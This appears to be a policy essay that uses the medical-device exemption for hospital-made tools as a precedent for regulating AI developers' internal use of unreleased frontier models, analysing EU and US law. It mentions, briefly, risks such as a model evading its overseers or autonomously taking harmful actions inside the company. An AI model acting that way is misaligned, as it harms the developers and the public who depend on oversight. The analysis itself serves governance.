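# In-house medical AI exemptions as a precedent for governing AI developers' internal use of their own models

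## Medical tools and AI models that stay with their makers

Hospitals make some of their own medical tools. A laboratory may mix the reagents for a genetic test, or an informatics team may write software for the hospital's clinicians. In the European Union and several other countries, the law exempts these tools from the outside review that a company must pass before selling similar ones. Developers of advanced AI also use their own models. They often use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before any customer has access, and they never release some of them. The duties in AI laws mostly depend on release, so it is uncertain how far those laws cover internal use. Lawmakers faced a similar problem earlier with hospital-made tools, and there is now a record of how their approach has worked.

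### Medical devices and the review before sale

In EU law, a medical device is an instrument, implant, reagent, program or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in people, such as diagnosing a disease, predicting its course or treating it. Devices range from adhesive bandages to pacemakers. Medicines, which act mainly by chemical or immunological means, fall under separate law.

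Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. A program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney failure from laboratory values is a device, even without any hardware, because its maker means it to inform a medical decision about a particular person. A spreadsheet program does not become a device because a doctor uses it, and a database that only stores and retrieves patient files is normally not a device either.

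Premarket review is the assessment such a product must undergo before it can be sold. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into classes by risk. For most products in the lowest class, the manufacturer checks its own work. For higher classes, it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The manufacturer sets up a quality management system (written procedures for design, production and the handling of faults) and compiles a technical file with clinical evidence that the device is safe and does what the manufacturer claims. The notified body audits the system, examines the file and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the product. The CE mark is therefore the manufacturer's own statement that the device meets the law, backed by an outside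 assessor for the riskier classes, and not a government approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration does the review itself. For many devices, it assesses whether the new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

As enacted in 2017, the EU rules put most software that guides diagnosis or treatment in a class that requires review by a notified body. If a wrong decision could lead to death or irreversible harm, the software goes in the highest class.

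### Devices that hospitals make for themselves

To reach patients lawfully in the EU, a product that meets the definition of a device must carry the CE mark unless it is under clinical investigation or performance study, custom-made for a particular patient, specially allowed by an authority, or made in-house by a health institution. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together representatives of all the member states, sets out this rule and its exceptions for hospitals and national authorities in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023).

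An in-house device is one that a health institution in the EU makes and uses only within itself, and that meets the conditions of Article 5(5) of the regulation. A health institution is an organisation whose main purpose is to treat patients or promote public health. Hospitals qualify, as do laboratories that have no contact with patients, but gyms and spas do not. For MDCG, "making" a device also includes combining existing products into a new device and modifying one device until it becomes another. One of its examples of an in-house device is medical software that a health institution develops and its own professionals use on site.

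Most of the regulation does not apply to an in-house device, which needs no CE mark and no outside review by a notified body before use. The device must still meet the same general safety and performance requirements as commercial devices, and the hospital must meet some further conditions. The guidance does not bind courts, but it is the fullest official account of how the exemption should work.

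The term "in-house" can mislead because it sounds like a description of where a device was made. In the EU definition, it is a legal status that a device has only while the conditions hold. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now recommends avoiding the term for this reason. The MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* states that a device made within a health institution does not automatically fall within the exemption. The main American counterpart is the laboratory-developed test, a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses.

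Suppose, as a running example, that a large hospital's data team trains a program on ten years of the hospital's own intensive-care records. Every fifteen minutes, the program reads each patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and latest laboratory results, and classes the patient as low, middle or high risk. The class appears beside the patient's name at the nursing station, and doctors start their rounds with the high-risk patients. The program does not order drugs or control machines, but a patient it wrongly classes as low risk may wait longer for help and may die before it arrives.

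A company would need a notified body's certificate before selling this intensive-care module to the hospital, but if the hospital builds the module itself and meets the conditions, it can use it without one. The code, the patients and the possible failures could be identical in both cases. The
 differences are who made the module and how widely it is distributed.

### AI models at work inside the company

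A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers usually combine it with tools, permissions and surrounding software to form an AI system. This matters for internal use because the same model can be fairly harmless in a chat window and far more consequential when it has privileged access to a company's computers.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development in that the system is already functioning, performing tasks and generating value, but only within the organisation that created it. Training a model is development, running it through exam questions or staged attacks to see what it does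 is testing, and letting it write code that the company then relies on is internal deployment. Release, or external deployment, begins when anyone outside the developer gets access, even a few chosen partners.

Internal deployment is more than a stage before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, stresses that it may be temporary or last for a model's whole life, and that the work can be anything from legal or personnel tasks to research on the next model.

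In practice, developers blur the line between testing and use. When Anthropic launched two new Claude models on 9 November 2026, it wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that during "prerelease testing" they had helped its engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Because the migrations were real work, the models were in internal deployment by the definitions above, and probably under test at the same time.

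Device law draws a comparable line based on a product's purpose. Laboratories can buy products labelled for research use only, which the device regulations do not cover. Once a health institution gives such a product a medical purpose and intends to use it that way on its own patients, MDCG treats the exemption's conditions as applying, even though the product itself has not changed. The shift from research to use is harder to spot with an AI model, since a researcher can study its code and start using the model in the same afternoon.

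Internal systems also tend to differ from those customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies often use for research and which comply with any request because they haven't been trained to refuse. On the developer's own servers, an internal system may read private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do there.

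The second running example, also invented, is a developer that has trained a model but not released it. The model reads the company's code, writes changes to it, starts experiments on the company's computers, studies the results and proposes the next experiment. The developer uses it to help build the model that will replace it. Engineers review some of its code changes closely, while other changes are added to the code once they pass automatic checks.

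This research model is close to current practice. Kwon and Casper report that by January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that AI wrote roughly 90 percent of the company's internal code and had described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

Both the intensive-care module and the research model do consequential work without ever being sold, but their mistakes affect different people. An error in the intensive-care module affects a patient in the building, where bedside staff might notice it. An error by the research model may hurt nobody that day, but it can remain in the code or training of its successor, which may be released to millions of people. Kwon and Casper make this point by calling internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment. A hospital's risk score is also usually modest software compared with what the device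 industry sells, whereas a developer's internal model may be the most capable system in existence.

### Internal use before release, 2022 to 2026

Using a model internally for months before release is not unusual, and the practice predates the present concern about it. When the American developer OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model had already been available inside the company for six months. Pistillo takes this figure from the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests.

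The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, with dates given in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Early in training, the developers saw signs of very strong general capabilities. For the first time, they arranged a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model behaves as its makers intend, before opening an early version to widespread internal use. They wanted some assurance that it would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and staff could use it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April, but did not make the model generally available, mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave access to a limited set of partner organisations for defensive security work, which counts as external deployment in this report.

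*Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) treats this case as typical of frontier companies, which it says deploy their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also says that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

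In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. The model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. According to Anthropic's risk report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning tasks in which the model acts over many steps by itself. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates as part of ordinary research. That may well be right, but heavy daily use for coding goes well beyond evaluating an exploratory version. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that a growing number of systems would only ever be used inside the companies that developed them, and Model 2 looks like an early example.

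OpenAI's practice in the same months was similar, though the company published fewer dates. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning a test the model had to pass before staff could use it. The overview does not give the date internal use began, so it does not show how long Astra was in use before customers had it. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledged that a model with strong hacking skills could take harmful actions by itself during internal development as well as after external deployment. The company had delayed parts of both the development and the release while it strengthened its protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that Anthropic also monitored internal pilot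 use before launch.

By late November the debate had moved from how long to wait before release to whether to release at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions inside the two companies. They said that both hold unreleased models far more powerful than any public model, and that some colleagues favour reserving future frontier models for internal deployment only. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check how the models compare. But there is public evidence of what an unreleased model can do, since an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

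All these cases come from two companies, and nearly everything known about them comes from what the companies chose to publish or what their employees chose to tell a reporter. Outsiders can measure the period of internal use before release only for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. This evidence is enough to call such use normal at the leading developers, but not to say whether the period is getting longer or shorter.

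### What hospital-made tools might teach

A rule that applies only once a model is released will miss some or all of its developer's internal use, depending on the rule's wording. Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to assumptions that AI law has inherited from product regulation: that development ends before deployment starts, that the danger comes from outside users, and that duties should attach when a product enters the market. Medical device law grew from the same assumptions, but its in-house exemption explicitly covers products that never enter the market. The question is what experience with exempt medical tools can teach about risks that escape rules triggered by release.

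Researchers studying internal AI deployment have already made similar comparisons. Stix and colleagues include novel medical devices in their review of how other safety-critical industries handle hazardous things before they reach the market. They focus mostly on biological agents and toxins, new chemical substances and new pesticides, which they judge closer to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm can spread. Kwon and Casper discuss nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. Others may have compared internal AI deployment with in-house devices in detail.

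The nuclear and pharmaceutical cases suit an argument for earlier oversight because officials in both can carry out inspections long before the public is exposed. The hospital exemption is a more awkward precedent, because lawmakers decided that tools already in use on patients could, under certain conditions, go without outside review.

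## When the law starts to apply: sale, first use or internal use

Every product law needs a trigger, an event that starts a legal duty. Lawmakers can choose a sale, a first use, or something earlier, such as the start of a large training run. Their choice determines whether device law imposes any duties on a hospital that builds its own intensive-care module, and whether AI law imposes any on a developer that does not release its research model.

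### Sale and first use in EU product law

EU product law usually starts to apply when a product is placed on the market or put into service. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business. Payment is irrelevant, so a free download counts. Putting into service is the first use of a product for its intended purpose, and it matters most for products that nobody sells. A factory that builds a press for its own production line never places the press on the market, but EU machinery rules apply once the factory starts to use it.

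If a company makes the intensive-care module, it places the module on the market when it supplies the first hospital. If the hospital's own data team makes it, nobody outside the hospital receives it, but the hospital is using it for its intended purpose once doctors begin their rounds with the patients it has marked as high risk. Similarly, the developer supplies the research model to no one, but engineers come to rely on the code it writes. A law that applies only on sale covers neither the hospital's own module nor the research model, whereas one that applies on first use can cover both if it defines first use broadly enough.

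The Medical Device Regulation's definition of putting into service does not clearly cover in-house use. It refers to the stage at which a device first reaches its final user, ready for use "on the Union market", so a hospital could argue that a device which never leaves the building has not reached any market. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI, rules out that argument for AI systems because, as Pistillo points out, its definition expressly includes supply "for own use in the Union".

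### From exclusion to conditional exemption

The EU's 1998 directive on diagnostic devices did not apply to devices that a health institution made and used on its own premises or close by, without transferring them to another legal entity. The 1993 directive on general medical devices had no such exemption, but hospitals and authorities commonly reached the same result by interpreting its triggers narrowly. On this reading, a device that its maker never made available on the market had been neither placed on the market nor put into service.

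The 2017 regulation reversed the default by covering devices that health institutions make and use themselves. It applies to them because Article 5(4) counts them as "having been put into service". Article 5(5) then exempts them from most of its requirements under stated conditions. The companion regulation on diagnostic devices, passed the same year, does the same.

A hospital that meets the regulation's conditions still needs no CE mark, but a careless one can lose the exemption. Suppose a hospital keeps no record of how it designed and tested the module. Under an exclusion like that of 1998, it has broken no device law as long as the module stays on the premises, though national health law and ordinary liability still apply. Under the regulation, it no longer meets the conditions, so using the unmarked module on patients is unlawful.

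The change also expands what a regulator can ask. Under an exclusion, the regulator can ask only whether the device has left the institution, while a conditional exemption lets it ask how and why the hospital made the device, because the exemption depends on the answers. People who cite hospital-made devices as a model for other fields usually mean the conditional exemption, which has existed in EU law only since 2017.

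### Britain and the United States

Britain left the EU's rules before the 2017 regulation took effect, and its law is still based on 2002 regulations that implemented the older EU directives. Regulation 33 exempts a diagnostic device if the health institution uses it on the premises where it was made, or in the immediate vicinity, and does not transfer it to another legal entity.

However, the intensive-care module is software, and the British regulations contain no exemption for general medical devices, which include software and implants. In its January 2026 guidance, the MHRA acknowledges this gap but advises health institutions to treat the exemption as applying to all devices, because its earlier guidance allowed this and hospitals have long relied on it. The agency intends to introduce a formal exemption in future regulations.

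A London hospital that runs the module therefore depends on the regulator's stated practice, not on a statute. That practice probably protects the hospital from action by the regulator, but it is less clear how much it would help if an injured patient sued, since guidance cannot change regulations. The trigger itself is fairly clear in Britain. The MHRA treats any sale, loan, hire, lease or gift of the device to another legal entity as placing it on the market, even if no money changes hands.

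American law links the review of medical devices to their commercial distribution. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer must notify the Food and Drug Administration at least 90 days before it introduces a device into interstate commerce for commercial distribution. The agency's regulations define commercial distribution as distribution of a device held or offered for sale, but exclude transfers between establishments of the same corporate group.

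A second rule exempts doctors, dentists and other licensed practitioners from registering with the agency as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. They also do not have to notify the agency before marketing a device, because that duty falls only on those who must register.

The module's status under American law is less clear. The hospital has a good argument that the law does not apply, because it does not offer the module for sale, which suggests that there is no commercial distribution. But the practitioner exemption is written for a doctor who adapts an instrument for her own patients, and a hospital's data team is not a licensed practitioner. The FDA has also taken the view that laboratory-developed tests are devices within its authority, even though laboratories do not sell them as products, and that view has long been contested.

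### One exemption leads to another

The AI Act applies to the module too, because a hospital that develops an AI system and uses it on its own wards puts it into service for its own use. The Act has no general exemption for health institutions. But most of its requirements for AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk, and the exemption in device law also affects that classification.

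Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires assessment by an outside body. For medical devices, this is a notified body. In June 2025, joint guidance by MDCG (2025) and the Artificial Intelligence Board applied these conditions to each class of device. Software in class IIa or above needs a notified body and is therefore high-risk. An in-house device that meets the conditions of Article 5(5) needs no notified body, so the guidance classes it as not high-risk.

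If a company sells the intensive-care module, the module is high-risk, and the company will have to meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. If the hospital builds identical software for the same patients, none of those requirements will apply. This odd result arises because lawmakers used outside review as a stand-in for risk. That works for commercial devices because device law requires outside review only for the riskier classes. But device law exempts in-house devices from review because of who makes and uses them, so the hospital's module drops out of the high-risk category without anyone having to judge it safe.

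MDCG seems aware of the difficulty. In a note to the same answer, it refers to the "inherent possible risks" of in-house medical AI and promises further guidance on suitable requirements. In the meantime, some of the AI Act still applies. Its ban on certain AI practices covers in-house devices, and its transparency rules for particular kinds of AI system do not depend on a device's risk class. The joint guidance is not binding, and its reasoning may be flawed.

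The gap concerns Annex III, a separate list of uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk whether or not a notified body is involved. It includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft places such a system under Article 6(1) if it is a medical device that meets that article's conditions. A triage tool that an emergency department builds for itself does not meet them, since no notified body reviews it, but it still fits the description in Annex III. The joint guidance bases its conclusion about in-house devices only on Article 6(1), so a hospital with such a tool would be unwise to treat the guidance as settling the matter. The intensive-care module sorts patients who have already been admitted, so it is probably outside Annex III.

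For now, the gap between the two versions of the module has little practical effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment that postponed several of the AI Act's deadlines, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a company selling the module has no high-risk duties under the AI Act either, though it still needs its certificate under device law.

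### The case that the AI Act covers internal deployment

For the research model, the main relevant EU law is the AI Act, which does not explicitly mention internal deployment. Pistillo, whose memorandum covers this issue in the most detail, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal systems, but argues that it does. The central argument has four premises, each taken from the Act's text.

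- Article 2(1)(a): the Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever those providers are based.
- Article 3(3): a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge.
- Article 3(11): putting into service includes supply for own use in the Union, for the system's intended purpose.
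- Article 3(1): the definition of an AI system turns on what the system does with its inputs, and draws no line between staff and customers as the people who supply them.

If these hold, a developer that gives its staff in the EU an internal system for real work has put that system into service, and the Act applies. The intended purpose is whatever use the provider has in mind, so a system that a developer builds for its own engineers has one.

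The weakest point in the case is the word "supply", which the Act does not define and which ordinarily implies a second party. Pistillo answers that other EU product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, use "supply" to explain "making available", and that a company can make a tool available to its own staff. The phrase "for own use" also supports him, because it would have no effect if supply always required a second party. Based on the text, this part of the case looks strong.

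Where a model must be used for the law to apply is less settled. Most frontier developers are American, and the memorandum acknowledges that nobody yet knows how authorities and courts will interpret "in the Union". A developer that runs its research model on servers in Nevada has plausibly supplied it for own use in the Union if engineers in Dublin use it every day, but the argument from Article 3(11) fails if only engineers in San Francisco use it.

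Two other provisions in Article 2(1) may bring such cases under the Act. Under point (b), the Act applies to deployers located in the Union, meaning anyone there who uses an AI system under their own authority. That would include a foreign developer's staff in Europe, wherever the system was built. Under point (c), the Act applies to providers and deployers in other countries when people use the system's output in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs an internal system abroad to automate AI research and then shares the results with colleagues in Europe, who use them in their work. A developer with no staff in the EU, and no one else there using the output, could still reasonably argue that the Act doesn't apply to it, at least until it released something there.

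Pistillo offers a fourth argument with less confidence. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a system or model available on the Union market, and Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's general guide to product law describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation extends a similar phrase to use in a trader's own business. Read together, these texts could mean that an internal tool is "placed on the market" as soon as a business starts to use it.

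This reading stretches the term so far that it almost covers putting into service as well, as Pistillo acknowledges. The drafters wrote of use "in the Union" in one definition and use "on the Union market" in the other, which suggests that they meant different things. I would give this reading little weight if the Commission had not since adopted something close to it for one kind of internal use.

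### The exclusions for research

Two provisions might take the research model back out of the Act. The first, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion ends when the developer begins to use the system for real work, which on Pistillo's reading includes internal deployment. Even before then, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text reproduced by the legislation database ETO AGORA.

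Article 2(6) is the more serious objection to the argument. It exempts a system or model from the Act if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which the provider built it and put it into service. But a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research and keeps the latter inside the Act once a system is in service. The developer uses the research model for research, but that research is meant to build a successor that the developer hopes to sell, which looks product-oriented.

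The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation. That regulation defines scientific research as experiments or analysis under controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. He draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. A small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would pass both tests. So would a model built to help researchers reverse-engineer how neural networks compute. A system that improves the efficiency of the company's chips, or the training methods for its next model, would fail the purpose test.

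He acknowledges the limits of the analogy. Large machines can serve pure science, as the Large Hadron Collider does, and the EU's data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development. Purpose is also hard to determine, since a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in next year's product. Because Article 2(6) refers to AI systems "or" AI models, it is unclear whether the exemption applies when a developer puts a general-purpose model, which it did not build for science alone, into a system that it did build for science alone. These points do little to help a developer whose research model writes production code, because "sole purpose" rules out a commercial purpose.

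### The objection about general-purpose models

The argument so far concerns AI systems, but the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which were written for the risks of frontier models. Article 2(1)(a) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. One can therefore object that the rules for general-purpose models never apply to a developer that only uses such a model internally, even if the system around the model is covered.

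Other parts of the text support the objection. Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 97 adds that the obligations on providers of general-purpose models should apply once the models are placed on the market. The drafters brought own use within a definition for systems but not for models, and the difference is hard to dismiss as an accident.

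Pistillo has three replies. The first is the broad reading of placing on the market, which has the weakness already described. The third is that the objection would lead to a perverse result, since the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow models and leave out the more capable general-purpose ones. That is a reasonable point about the Act's purpose, but many laws have perverse results, and he notes that lawmakers may have wanted to regulate models more lightly than systems.

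The second and more important reply is that Recital 97 also covers a provider that integrates its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. In that case, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The research model can write code and start experiments only as part of an AI system with tools and permissions. When the developer integrates the model into such a system and puts it into service for its own use, the model therefore counts as placed on the market under the recital. Kwon and Casper accept this reasoning and conclude that most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company would be covered.

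The reply depends heavily on Recital 97. The EU's Court of Justice allows a recital to clarify an article but not to override it, and Pistillo relies on that limit elsewhere in his memorandum to argue against a recital that would widen the research exemption. The central dispute is whether Recital 97 explains "placing on the market" or adds a new trigger to Article 2. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, support the reply by repeating the recital's sentence as a special case in which a model counts as placed on the market.

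### The carve-out for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains the EU AI Act's nearest equivalent to the hospital exemption. Under the recital, the obligations for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not "essential" to a product or service it supplies to others and do not affect anyone's rights. A developer would qualify if it used a small model to summarise its meeting minutes, but not if it used the same model to screen job applicants, because screening affects their rights.

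The recital's next sentence excludes the models that matter most here from the carve-out. It states that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this standard if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps developers use to measure computing power.

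The two sentences are in tension, since one uses "in any case not" and the other "always". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, reconciles them by limiting the exemption to cases where the internal processes are not essential to a product or service for others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model does not carry systemic risk.

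The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list some internal use among their examples of placing a model on the market. The use must be essential to a product or service for outsiders, or affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the example. This goes further than the recital, which only sets out when obligations do not apply. The Commission now treats some internal use as market placement in its own right, even if the model has not been integrated into a system.

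A developer could argue that the research model is not essential for providing a product, because customers do not use it and the company could presumably build its next model with human engineers alone, only more slowly. But if the model writes most of the successor's code and designs its experiments, the company would struggle to call this a side activity. The question may not matter for a frontier model, because a model with systemic risk does not qualify for the carve-out under any reading of "essential".

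Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation sets no limit on risk, so a hospital that meets its conditions can use the exemption even for software in the highest class. The AI Act's carve-out does have a risk threshold, but it sets almost no conditions for models below it. A developer whose model is below the threshold and whose use is purely internal has no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models, which makes the carve-out closer to the 1998 exclusion than to the current hospital exemption.

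The guidelines leave it unclear whether "always" covers a systemic-risk model that the developer never places on the market in any sense. They define a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and providers are expected to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training has finished. These duties begin well before any release, but Pistillo warns against confusing early duties on a model that is otherwise covered with the question of whether an unreleased model is covered at all. The Commission's FAQ describes the notification duty as one for models "to be placed on the EU market", and a company with no plans to release a model could cite that wording to argue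 that the duty doesn't apply.

Under the lifecycle rule, in the copy at PPC Land, everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run counts as the same model. If a developer sells one version in Europe and keeps another, without the safety training, for its researchers, the internal version would seem to be covered as part of the model on sale. Coverage would then be in dispute only for models from separate training runs that never reach the European market and for models that have not reached it yet. Anthropic's Model 2 may be an example of the first group.

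All of this remains interpretation. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them and wants each case assessed on its facts. A July 2026 notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, announced that the Commission's AI Office could now enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. A developer that keeps a frontier model for internal use, including by staff in Europe, would take a real legal risk if it assumed that the Act did not apply, though it would not be certain to lose.

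### What "deploy" means in American AI laws

American lawmakers have addressed internal use more directly in two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The state laws regulate large developers of frontier models in nearly identical language. The table gives the wording of all three measures as Kwon and Casper report it, with the status of each in January 2026.

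| Law | Meaning of "deploy" | Wording on internal use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Make a frontier model available to a third party | Developers must assess catastrophic risk from "internal use", and review assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally" | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Nearly identical, but limited to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York | Signed December 2025 |
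| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release a system or give access to it "outside the custody of the developer" | None of its own; covers developers of advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" | Introduced 29 September 2025 |

None of the three definitions of "deploy" includes the research model, much as the FDA's definition of commercial distribution excludes transfers within a corporate group. The state laws add internal use as a separate trigger. They require a public transparency report only when a model is deployed to a third party, so a developer that never releases the research model never has to publish one about it. But the developer must explain in its published safety framework how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers, and must report to the state on that risk.

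Neither state defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper list some possible measures: how long or how much staff use a model, how deeply the company has built it into other systems, or how far people rely on its output. For example, three engineers might let the research model change production code without human review, while two thousand colleagues use another model to polish their emails. Only the email use is extensive by headcount, but only the coding use, which is probably more dangerous, is extensive by reliance.

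The vagueness of "extensively" may do less harm than it seems to, because in the provisions that Kwon and Casper quote, the word applies only to the duty to review risk assessments as part of a decision to begin extensive internal use. The duties to cover internal use in the framework and to report on it have no such qualifier. But the law leaves unclear when a developer must have reviewed its assessments. This matters because that review is the closest either statute comes to a check before internal use begins.

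Even with a good definition, it would be hard to fix the date when use began. A hospital usually knows when it switched on an intensive-care module, because someone had to train the nurses and install the display. A developer may never make a comparable decision. Staff might try a research model on a few experiments, then connect it to the code, then stop checking its smaller changes. Kwon and Casper describe this gradual shift from experiment to reliance as a general problem for laws that treat deployment as a single event. The AI Act's "first use" has the advantage of coming early in the process, but someone still has to decide which use was the first for the intended purpose.

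New York also has an even earlier trigger, which has no equivalent in California. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. The statement identifies the company, not its individual internal models, but it is required even if no model has been released or used extensively.

The federal bill is the least suited to internal deployment, even though it covers developers whether or not they deploy anything. Every covered developer must take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that trains a sufficiently large model purely to automate its own research might well be covered, if such research counts as use in commerce. However, the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying. As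 Kwon and Casper observe, a developer that keeps the system in its custody does not deploy it as the bill defines deployment, so the ban does not apply.

Federal law could also displace the two state statutes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calls for a national framework that would override state laws that conflict with it. The order does not itself override any state law, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that. If Congress replaced the state laws with a law that used the federal bill's definition of "deploy", American law would lose its clearest provisions on internal use.

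## What counts as staying inside

A law that treats internal use differently from release has to define what counts as internal. American AI laws do this in a few words, such as "third party" or "custody", and leave the rest to interpretation. Medical device regulators have been more specific, because hospitals make reagents, implants, apps and software that are borderline cases. The regulators' rulings depend mainly on which organisation has the device and where people use it.

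### One legal entity, sometimes in several buildings

Under Article 5(5)(a) of the Medical Device Regulation, a hospital may not transfer an in-house device to another legal entity, meaning an organisation with its own standing in law. MDCG explains that several hospitals can be one legal entity, even in different places, if a single organiser runs them with the same organisation number, quality management system and healthcare strategy. One hospital can also contain several legal entities. The hospital with the intensive-care module could therefore install it at a sister hospital 200 kilometres away that belongs to the same legal entity, but not at a clinic one floor down that belongs to a different one. National authorities may clarify the term for their own health systems, so what counts as one legal entity can vary between countries.

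According to MDCG, a device cannot be in-house if anyone uses it outside the legal entity at any point in its lifecycle. This rule is easy to apply to a machine. But if a hospital lends a copy of its software to another hospital, it is unclear whether "the device" means that copy or the program itself. If it means the program, the lending hospital would lose the exemption for its own use too.

Other organisations may still help to make the device. In Britain, the MHRA lets a hospital subcontract the work if it keeps enough responsibility and control, for example through specifications and regular audits. MDCG does not count a written protocol for making or using an in-house device as a device, so hospitals can share protocols freely. A laboratory may publish instructions for making its reagent, for example, but may not supply the reagent itself to another organisation. This distinction is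 harder to draw for software, because complete source code is close to being both the instructions and the device.

### Premises and users

Britain's exemption also requires use on or near the hospital's premises. MHRA's *Illustrative examples* applies this condition and the legal-entity condition to particular products. An antibiotic dosage calculator is exempt if a hospital trust develops it and only the trust's own professionals use it, on the premises. Hospital software is not exempt if an outside organisation's staff use it, even in the same building, because the hospital has transferred it to another legal entity.

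In Britain, other products fail to qualify for the exemption because of where people use them. They include an app for patients at home and an implant that leaves in the patient's body. A communication aid that goes home with the patient also fails to qualify even though it still belongs to the clinic, so keeping legal ownership is not enough.

The EU regulation has no premises condition. MDCG guidance allows a health institution's staff to use medical software remotely, provided the institution does not make it available to another legal entity. A consultant who checks the intensive-care module from home is using an in-house device under the EU guidance but might not be under the British wording, although the MHRA probably did not have such cases in mind. The MHRA is considering changes for care outside hospitals and exploring whether to let hospitals transfer devices to one another.

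Use by the institution's own staff is the safest case, but neither regulator strictly requires it. MDCG allows lay people to use an in-house self-test inside the institution. It does not accept an app that patients use to enter or look up medical data, because they operate it outside the institution. This holds even if a professional later acts on the data.

### The device stays and its results travel

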